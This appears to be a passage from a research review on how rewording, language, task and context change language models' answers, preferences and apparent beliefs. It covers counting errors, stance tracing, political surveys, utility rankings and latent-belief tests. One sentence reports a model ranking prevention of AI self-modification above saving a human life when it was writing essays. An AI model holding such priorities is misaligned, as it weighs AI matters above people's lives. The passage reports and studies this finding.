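| The list first, then "How many times does 'apple' appear?" | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences of 'apple' in this sequence" | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in" | 8 |

The first wording also produced the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. None of these separators helped the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 counted correctly with only spaces between the words.

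Venkatesh trained linear probes on lists of 3 to 15 words and could read the correct count from the model's vectors at nearly every layer, even when the model's answer was wrong. He then applied the model's final step to earlier vectors to see which number ranked highest at each layer. Under the first wording, "10" ranked highest on entering layer 26 of 28, but that layer's feed-forward block then moved "14" above it. The block also moved "14" to the top for lists of 11 and 12 words, so "14" seems to be a default that does not depend on the exact count.

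Removing the block's output moved the scores toward the right number, but the model still answered "14" for a list of ten words. Replacing the output with its average from lists of different words changed the answer to 11. This replacement gave correct answers for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15. The block therefore accounts for only part of the error.

The trigger for the default is also unclear. Under the "How many times" wording, "10" was the leading candidate going into layer 26 too, but there the block kept it in first place. Something else in the vector, set by earlier layers, must determine whether the block replaces it.

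Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the right count but fails to output it. The probe is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each extra "apple" also made the prompt longer. The probe may have detected the prompt's length, which the model could encode without representing it as the answer to the question.

### Tracing a change of stance

Political opinions have no correct answer, but a researcher can still trace how rewording changes a model's response. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, had four open models rate 239 policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two kinds of rewrite reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite. Four kept it:

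- switching between active and passive
- starting with "It is … that"
- starting with "What …"
- replacing a verb with a phrase such as "make a request"

Replacing a verb had the least effect. For Gemma-3-4B, the meaning-preserving rewrites typically shifted the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for resampling the same prompt. Ratings of different statements typically differed by more than 2 points, so the policy affected the rating more than the wording did.

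To trace these shifts, Huang and colleagues ran a model on the original statement and saved its internal outputs at the last token of the prompt. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced one of its outputs with the saved one and checked whether the original rating returned. They compared the full spread of probability over the seven ratings, using a distance that counts both how much probability moves and how many points it moves. If d₀ is the distance between the original and rewritten statements' ratings, and d is the distance that remains after the swap, then

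restoration = 1 − d / d₀

If a rewrite moves all the probability from 6 to 3, d₀ is 3. A swap that reduces the distance to 0.6 has a restoration score of 0.8.

Swapping the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best. Swapping the output of only its feed-forward part or its attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, worked much less well. This is expected because a layer's whole output carries forward everything the model has computed at that position, while each part only adds to it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps show where a replacement is enough to restore the stance, not where the shift began. An error in how an early layer processes the sentence could carry through to later layers.

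The tracing also provides less evidence about paraphrases than about negation. For the larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, the team traced only rewrites that reversed the meaning, because the others caused too few changes of stance. The evidence on paraphrases therefore comes only from the two 4-billion-parameter models, and for Qwen3-4B it covers only one kind of rewrite. For reversals in all four models, the team used cases in which the model correctly changed its stance.

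### Training a model to ignore the form of a prompt

If a model's sensitivity to wording is learned, different training might reduce it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, tests this by changing how a model learns from several phrasings of the same example.

To test whether some templates are simply bad, the thesis first compares the gap between the best and worst template for each example with the gap between the best and worst template overall. On average, 54% of the per-example gap comes from particular pairings of template and example, which no fixed ranking of templates can explain. This fits the benchmark results in which overall scores hold steady while individual answers change. Choosing one good template would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

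During training, each phrasing produces its own gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In two Llama models, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The 57% is less dramatic than it sounds, because random gradients from only three phrasings would conflict for 75% of parameters.

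Prompt-TIES, one of the two new methods, first discards the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient. For each parameter, it then picks the sign, positive or negative, with the greater total size and averages only the values with that sign. Suppose three phrasings give a parameter 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and all three values remain after the first step. The ordinary average is 0.3, but Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.1 and uses 0.5. The second method, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by size.

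The experiments used four models, trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different tasks. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the new methods nearly halved the variation in score across phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation. Neither did a penalty for differences between a model's outputs, similar to the consistency loss that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT.

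The main score measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so some of the improvement may come from more consistent formatting, with no change in what the model can work out.

The methods also need more memory, because they store a separate gradient for every phrasing, and the datasets had up to 15. The experiments divided these gradients among several processors when possible. Training on every phrasing takes several times as many steps as training on one, with or without these methods. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the experiments saved memory by training only a small set of added parameters. The thesis recommends its methods only when training adjusts the whole model, and the experiments did this only for the two small models.

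## Reworded questions about values

A model can name the capital of Scotland correctly under every wording because it has learned the fact. The question of whether the rich pay too much tax has no factual answer, so accuracy neither explains nor limits how consistently a model answers it. A tester can only compare the model's answers with one another. Researchers ask such questions because a model with political or moral leanings might influence its many users. They usually take the questions from a survey written for people.

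Survey results could support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a model gives the same answer to every wording of a question. A stronger claim is that the model keeps the same priorities, such as placing lives above money, even if some of its answers change. The strongest is that the model has a value that guides what it does outside the survey.

### The Political Compass Test

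Much of the early work used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argued that the results don't reveal a model's values because they depend too much on how the questions are asked.

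Their first objection was that models often don't choose an option. They gave ten models the statements and the four options without requiring a choice. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the statements, and neither version of GPT-4 ever picked one. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had therefore forced the model to choose. A forced answer is weak evidence of a leaning if the model would otherwise have stayed neutral.

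Röttger and colleagues then required the models to choose an answer and varied only the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across ten wordings, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". For each model, the two most distant results were farther apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

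These counts make the models look less stable than a pairwise score would, because a statement counts as contradictory if even one of its ten wordings produces a different verdict. If nine wordings agree and one doesn't, only 9 of the 45 pairs of wordings conflict (20%), while in an even split 25 conflict (56%). GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 37% of the statements, so its pairwise consistency must have been between about 79% and 93%.

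Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test to measure this kind of broad position, citing earlier evidence that the direction of models' political bias is the same across questionnaires. This is a reasonable defence of claims about direction, but it doesn't justify quoting a model's exact coordinates.

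### Models compared with people

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion later the same year. They had GPT-4 write questions on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Their dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, but this total counts every rewording and translation separately. Without them, there are about 760 questions on 180 topics. The team measured four kinds of consistency:

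- across paraphrases of one question
- across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question
- across translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

For multiple-choice questions, the team used the probabilities a model assigned to supporting and opposing the topic. They found the distribution closest on average to all the answers in a group, then measured how far the answers were from it. The score is 0 if all the answers are identical and about 0.46 if they flip completely between support and opposition.

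The team also surveyed 165 people in English on controversial American topics. Of these, 84 answered several related questions on one topic, and 81 answered every paraphrase of the questions they received. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as these people on both measures. The table shows inconsistency across related questions, so lower scores mean greater consistency.

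| Respondent | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned for chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Like the people, the chat model was very consistent on some topics and very inconsistent on others. Its inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model, which had only been pretrained, scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, because a person can object to euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

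The comparison with people favours the models. Each person gave a single answer, which counts as a probability of 100%, so switching sides counts as the largest possible change. A model that goes from 55% support to 45% has also changed its preferred answer, but its score stays close to 0.

The same problem affects the finding that base models were generally more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. When the prompt changed, most of the base models changed their top answer more often, although their probabilities moved less. They spread probability more evenly over the options, so a small shift could change the top answer. Whether base models are more consistent therefore depends on whether the tester compares probabilities or chosen answers. The text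 and figures in Moore and colleagues' study also conflict on whether the base version of Llama 3 was more consistent on paraphrases.

Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics, in every language and country tested. On related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on these topics as on controversial ones, while the difference for GPT-4o was only about 17%. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 91% to 98% of the original uncontroversial questions but only 64% to 82% of the controversial ones, so a model that always answered "yes" would look almost perfectly consistent on uncontroversial topics. That tendency can't explain why models were also more consistent on paraphrases of uncontroversial questions. Paraphrases of a question normally call for the same answer, so always answering "yes" would look consistent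 on either kind of topic.

The two 2024 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on a 7-billion-parameter model and on GPT-3.5, while Moore and colleagues' favourable result applies to larger models. A pairwise consistency of 79% to 93% could also be called "relatively consistent" or unreliable, depending on the purpose. All of these models are now well out of date.

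### Survey questions and moral dilemmas

*The Generation Gap* (2024) used 249 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and trust. It put each question in eight different prompts. Answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but at least six of the eight prompts produced the majority answer on 68.1% of them. The researchers therefore averaged each question's answers over the eight prompts.

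Shen and colleagues asked whether a better way of reading a model's answer would remove the problem. They tested ten instruction-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, along with some base models, on 206 questions from the survey. They compared three common methods:

- taking the probability of each option's letter
- scoring the whole text of each option
- letting the model write an answer ten times and counting its choices

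The team changed the prompt's format without changing its meaning. One version started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and another first showed a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with numbers. Of the three methods, scoring the whole option was the most stable on average, but none was reliably stable in mid-sized models. All three were more stable in larger models. Models that were sensitive to the prompt's format also tended to be sensitive to the order and labels of the options, with a correlation of 0.90 for the letter method and 0.93 for written answers.

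*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that Rupprecht and colleagues changed the phrasing of both questions and answer options. They found that several models were significantly sensitive to these changes, in ways that resembled the biases of human respondents. A single wording is therefore a poor way to measure a model's leaning. The sensitivity doesn't show that the model has no stable leaning, since people's answers also depend on a survey's design.

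Moral dilemmas give similar results. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, for example a boy or an elderly man. They tested two sizes of Llama 3 on five paraphrases in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses. Any two paraphrases produced the same choice 81% of the time (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56). The larger model was more consistent.

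### How answers can correlate while the average moves

The Political Compass Test has since been repeated with newer models. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They reworded the statements by using software to translate them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements. They averaged each model's answers over four runs and compared the two versions statement by statement. Across the five models, the correlation between answers to the original and reworded statements was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. For GPT-5.2 alone, the correlation in English was 0.947.

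Despite these high correlations, four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the English economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10. In the original English version, all five models were within 1.4 points of one another, so shifts of this size can change which model appears most left-wing. Even the largest shift would leave every model left of centre.

The two results are compatible because correlation measures whether statements rated high under one wording are also rated high under the other. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change it. Suppose a model rates four statements 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and rewording raises each rating by 0.5. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, but the average has risen by 0.5.

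Small changes in individual answers can also add up to a large change in the test score. Each answer to the 18 economic statements adds points to the left or right, and the formula divides their sum by 8. If rewording moved every answer's points 0.5 to the right, the final score would rise by 18 × 0.5 / 8, or about 1.1 points. The reported correlations cover all 62 statements, so they could easily remain high if only the economic answers shifted.

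A correlation above 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a model still distinguishes between the statements it accepts and those it rejects. This fits Huang, Padó and Weeber's finding that the policy affected a model's rating more than the wording did. Such a correlation is poor evidence, however, that the model's political score is accurate to within a point or two.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues caution that they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not explain the whole shift. Chance variation between runs is probably too small to explain most of it. The economic score's standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.7 points on the original English questionnaire, and averaging four runs halves that. Translating a statement into German and back may also change its meaning slightly.

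Changing the language had a larger effect on some models. GPT-3.5's economic score went from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French. The five models form ten pairs, and the order of the two models' scores reversed in four or five of those pairs in Spanish or French, depending on the language and axis. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 points apart on the English social axis.

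### Wording compared with situation

People usually encounter a model's preferences when it does a task for them, such as writing an article, rather than in a survey. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task matters more than the wording. Five models chose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They did this either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason briefly before choosing.

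The researchers directly compared the effects of wording and task in one model, Llama-3.3-70B, by testing whether changing each one significantly altered its choices across all pairs of 15 countries.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Randomness of the model's sampling | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

A test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm about once in 20 comparisons. If the 30 comparisons for wording were independent, chance alone would produce at least three false alarms about 19% of the time. Rewording therefore had no clear effect here, but the task did. These percentages count detectable changes and don't measure their size.

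Changing the task also made a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons across all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least, with 15. Rewording usually affects larger models less, but more capable models may also be better at adapting their answers to the task, which could explain this result. For example, a model could choose a different country for a Reddit post to suit the likely preferences of Reddit users. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this kind of adjustment from a change in the model's own preferences.

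That explanation works less well for factual traits such as life expectancy, which doesn't depend on who is reading. Changing the task still made a significant difference in 31% of comparisons about democracy and life expectancy, compared with 40% for subjective traits.

The same study tested an influential claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models develop coherent values. On this view, numbers called utilities can summarise a model's choices, with higher numbers for outcomes the model chooses more often. Mazeika and colleagues had found that these values held up under rewording and translation. In each of the five contexts, Trhlik and colleagues estimated utilities for 50 outcomes, including one death averted in a given region, a gain of money and a nuclear war.

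The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but that figure mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as saving a life versus owing money. Within the human lives category, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across the models. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 4 and outcome B has a utility of 2 in a news article, so A is worth two Bs. If the utilities are 5 and 1 in a Reddit post, A still ranks higher but is now worth five Bs, a 2.5-fold change. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Between two contexts, the typical change was 1.55-fold. These rates become unreliable when a utility is close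 to zero, which may explain why some changed more than 38-fold.

Some changes in rank involved choices that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. So a model can have a stable broad ranking, with lives generally above money, while its position on a specific trade-off depends on the task.

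### Preferences with different training histories

Two models can give the same survey answers and still differ in how easily someone can change those answers. To examine this, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, deliberately gave models political preferences. They took 200 American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and reworded some of them in 25 ways each. They trained models on the rewordings, with a controlled mixture of Democratic and Republican answers, then tested them on the original wordings.

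The preferences carried over to the original wordings. After one stage of training, the Llama-3.1-8B models ranged from almost never to almost always siding with Democrats, depending on the training mixture. When the models answered directly, they were typically more one-sided than their training data. Reasoning before answering reduced this effect.

Further training to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers returned a model to neutral, however strong its preference had been. A balanced set had much less effect with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Neutralising a strong preference with that method required data in which the other party's answers were a clear majority.

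Liu and colleagues then tried to push each model toward the side it didn't favour. The flip rate is the share of answers on the model's favoured side that switched to the other side. The table shows average flip rates for models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt attributes the opposing answer to a source | Prompt orders the opposing answer | Partial removal of the second stage | Further training on opposing answers |
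|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that favoured Democratic answers after both stages were much harder to move with a prompt than models that had been neutral after the first. Models that had first favoured Republican answers and then reversed, shown in the last row, resisted the prompts most. This resistance therefore seems to have come from a clear preference after the first stage, whichever side it was on, rather than from consistent training. Perhaps such training teaches a model to answer firmly, but the study did not establish the reason.

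Agreement between the two stages did matter when the researchers changed the model's parameters. Partly removing the second stage of training flipped 59% of answers in the reversed models and 1% in models trained the same way twice. This is largely expected, since removing the later training brings back some of the earlier preference.

The table covers one 8-billion-parameter model, one political divide and questions that the training had covered. The prompts also put pressure on the model, which rewording does not. A model may comply with a prompt that orders it to pick an answer without any change in its usual preference. Still, the experiment shows that a survey score alone can't show how durable a preference is.

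### From short answers to conduct

A value that guides what a model does should appear in its longer writing as well as in its choices. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure favours honesty and courage, while silence favours privacy and independence. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. They then asked each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, putting the values it preferred first, and estimated its preferences again from the order of the arguments.

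The two sets of preferences correlated weakly in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Post-training to align the models with human preferences modestly improved the match. Preferences also varied with the number of arguments in an answer. Those from answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from answers with 5.

The weak correlation makes it risky to infer from a model's multiple-choice answers which values it will emphasise in an essay, but it doesn't prove that the models held different values in short and long answers. The two estimates come from very different measurements, and errors in either one lower the correlation. A model may also put its arguments in a conventional order instead of following the instruction. OLMo 7B's repeated long answers agreed poorly even with each other, so they could not have matched its short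 ones closely.

Shen and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday situations with two possible actions. In the situation matching the question about how important family is, someone's spouse suggests that her elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The tested models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers compared these ratings with the models' survey answers.

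Most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the survey answers accounted for roughly 1% to 9% of the variation in the ratings. Two mid-sized Qwen models had the highest correlations, around 0.4, while some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. The situations may partly explain these weak results, since someone who values family highly could still think a care home is best for the parents. GPT-4 checked that the actions fitted the values, but the researchers did not review every example.

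Even the ratings of actions are answers to questions, so they don't show what a model would do if it had to act. A developer who wants to know whether a model favours some countries when it writes news articles should test it on news articles. Survey answers that stay the same under many wordings can't replace that test, because the model may behave differently when given a task.

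## Whether answers to many prompts reveal one belief

A model that names Edinburgh as Scotland's capital under four wordings and London under a fifth is right in 80% of cases. It is harder to say whether the model believes that Edinburgh is the capital, because philosophers disagree about what must stay stable for a system to count as believing something.

### What a belief requires

On the dispositional view, to believe something is to tend to act and react as a believer would. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adapts this view to machines and writes "belief*", with an asterisk, to leave consciousness aside. A model has the belief* that Edinburgh is the capital if it does the following:

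- consistently says so when asked
- often gives answers that fit the fact when the fact bears on another question
- rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it
- commonly draws the conclusions that follow from it
- keeps these tendencies unless it meets evidence against the fact

A model that fails one paraphrase in five falls short of the first condition. But people are inconsistent too, and Schwitzgebel asks only that the description be good enough for the purpose at hand. Schwitzgebel's earlier *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* allows for "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say that someone has a belief or that they lack it. The other conditions could settle such a case. If the model plans a trip to the Scottish capital and books a hotel in Edinburgh, an occasional answer of "London" matters less.

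Interpretationists ask whether attributing a belief helps to predict what a system does. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a version of this view by Goldstein and Lederman, which looks for fairly simple beliefs and desires that predict behaviour well. The belief that the answer is Edinburgh predicts four of the model's five answers, while the belief that it is London predicts only one. If the model says "London" only when it has to complete an unfinished sentence, an observer could add that exception and predict all five, but each added exception makes the attribution less useful.

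Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They want to find a representation of truth, meaning some internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and affects the output. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
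- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

By these standards, the answer "London" alone doesn't show what went wrong. The internal state may mark "Edinburgh is the capital" as true under all five wordings, in which case the model failed to use that information in one answer. If the marking changes with the wording, the representation is less coherent.

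Coherence alone is too weak a test, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of truth. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that was more than 80% accurate on simple facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included sentences with "not". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile for this purpose and need to be grounded in behaviour.

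In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings". They found models could be fairly coherent in this way, but they caution that answers to questions give only a limited view of belief.

### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea, using many kinds of answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In medicine, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, it was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In social science, it was which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

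For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. Three were estimates: a probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described four decision rules in three ways each. For example, these three prompts all call for a "yes" if the chance of disease is at least 20%:

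- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

If the model acts on a belief about the patient, one number should predict all 16 outputs. Call this number z, the latent belief, which runs from 0 (certainly healthy) to 1 (certainly ill). For each decision prompt j, the statistical model is

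logit Pr(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), aⱼ sets how readily the language model says yes to that prompt, and bⱼ sets how strongly the answer depends on z. The researchers required bⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief in disease can only make screening more likely. They also tied z to the model's stated probabilities, which should equal z on average.

For a prompt with a = 2.77 and b = 2, a z of 20% gives logit(z) = −1.39, so the right-hand side is about 0 and the chance of a "yes" is 50%. The chance is 16% at z = 10% and 88% at z = 40%. With a = 13.86 and b = 10, the chance is still 50% at z = 20%, but the model would almost never say yes at 10% and would almost always say yes at 40%.

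Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from either the three estimates or the 13 decisions and used it to predict the other outputs. They measured success with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order and equals 0.5 for guessing.

The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. The strongest of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Terra, is behind the leading models of late 2026.

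Weaker models also treated equivalent prompts differently. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes under the matching probability rule. Such a model can state a probability of 60%, turn down a favourable bet and still be fairly predictable from one number, because each way of posing the decision has its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder note that caution about bets could also reflect risk aversion. The strongest model showed little of this effect and came closest to following the stated rules.

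### Transfer to new framings and areas

A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of prompt that the statistical model has never seen. For this, the researchers replaced the separate values for each prompt with two shared ones:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the probability above which the instructions call for a "yes". With α = 0, β = 2 and z = 20%, the chance of a "yes" is 84% when τ is 10% and 20% when τ is one third.

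They then fitted the formula to two of the three framings, such as probability rules and costs, and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three areas, and finally changed both the framing and the area. The predictions for the most capable models still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but accuracy dropped sharply for weaker models.

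This transfer is the best evidence in the study. A formula with enough free parameters can fit almost any set of answers, but there is no obvious reason why one fitted to bets about werewolves would predict decisions about kidney patients unless the model handles probabilities similarly in both.

### What else could produce one number

The 16 prompts are different tasks, not paraphrases, which makes the test harder in one respect because a model must turn the same estimate into a number, a bet and a decision. But every prompt about a patient repeated the same profile word for word, so the experiment cannot show whether z would stay the same if someone reworded the profile. A model could be highly coherent across the 16 tasks and still give a different set of answers when the profile is reworded.

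The prompts also told the model to reason before answering, so a strong model could work out a fresh probability each time and then apply the rule. An interpretationist can still count this as belief, because attributing the belief to the model predicts its answers. But the answers are weaker evidence that the model had a settled opinion before it was asked.

One number is enough to describe each belief because each unknown has only two possible values. A belief about which of four cities is a capital would take three numbers, since the fourth probability follows from the others. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that such two-way decisions are a very limited part of what people use models for, and say they chose them because they allow a mathematically precise test.

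A shared bias could also produce a single number. If a model used only age and treated every patient over 65 as high-risk, its estimates, bets and decisions would rise and fall together. The researchers tried a version with two latent numbers and another with more flexible curves, and neither predicted better. That counts against a mixture of separate tendencies, but a single bias would pass both checks. Transfer between areas is better evidence against a shared bias, since age can't help a model find a werewolf, although a different bias could operate in each area. A biased belief may also still be a belief, just as a doctor who pays too much attention to age still has opinions about patients, even if they are poor.

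Predictability doesn't imply truth either. The method infers z from the model's own outputs, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could score very well. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the decisions contained information about the true outcome that z lacked, and for capable models they found very little. But a model whose decisions had nothing to do with the truth would also pass that check. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the study is evidence of coherence and, through transfer, of something like uniformity in behaviour, but accuracy needs a separate test. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

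### Related facts and misleading company

The latent-belief experiment varies what the model has to do with a case, whereas *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question the same and varies the context around it. The study started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 random samples. Adding misleading context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that several other agents favoured Palis.

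The researchers suspected that an answer holds up better when the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score for this, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for m related questions. If a model is always right on the main question and right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time on four related ones, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. If the last rate drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.52. A single related question that the model never gets right makes it zero.

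Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 questions, each with about eight related facts. For each of four models, they took the questions the model always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows accuracy after the model read misleading remarks from other agents or misleading text from sources such as blogs and academic papers.

| Model | Agents: low score | Agents: high score | Sources: low score | Sources: high score |
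|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Knowing related facts was associated with an advantage of 8 to 12 points in every comparison. The losses were far smaller than in the pilot test, so the figure of 33.8% depends as much on the strength of that particular interference as on the model. The gap between the two groups showed no clear trend across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

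The score may partly reflect how familiar a subject is, and a model would do better on familiar subjects for many reasons. A model also isn't always wrong to change its answer when other agents disagree with it. Schwitzgebel's last condition allows a belief to change when new evidence arrives, and agreement among several agents is some evidence, even when they are wrong. The fairer test is the part of the study in which the added statements were true but about the wrong person, because those statements give the model no reason to change its answer.

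More recent models seem less likely to change their answers under pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted conversational manipulation in all five areas tested.

### Absent, out of reach or tied to a context

The one "London" among four "Edinburghs" has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results. The model may never have learned the fact, in which case "Edinburgh" was a good guess. It may have learned the fact but failed to retrieve it when the question was worded that way. Or it may hold one view in some contexts and a different view in others.

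| Reading | Answers to other prompts | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | Answers follow what is common or plausible, and related questions often fail | Hints toward a wrong city work as well as hints toward Edinburgh |
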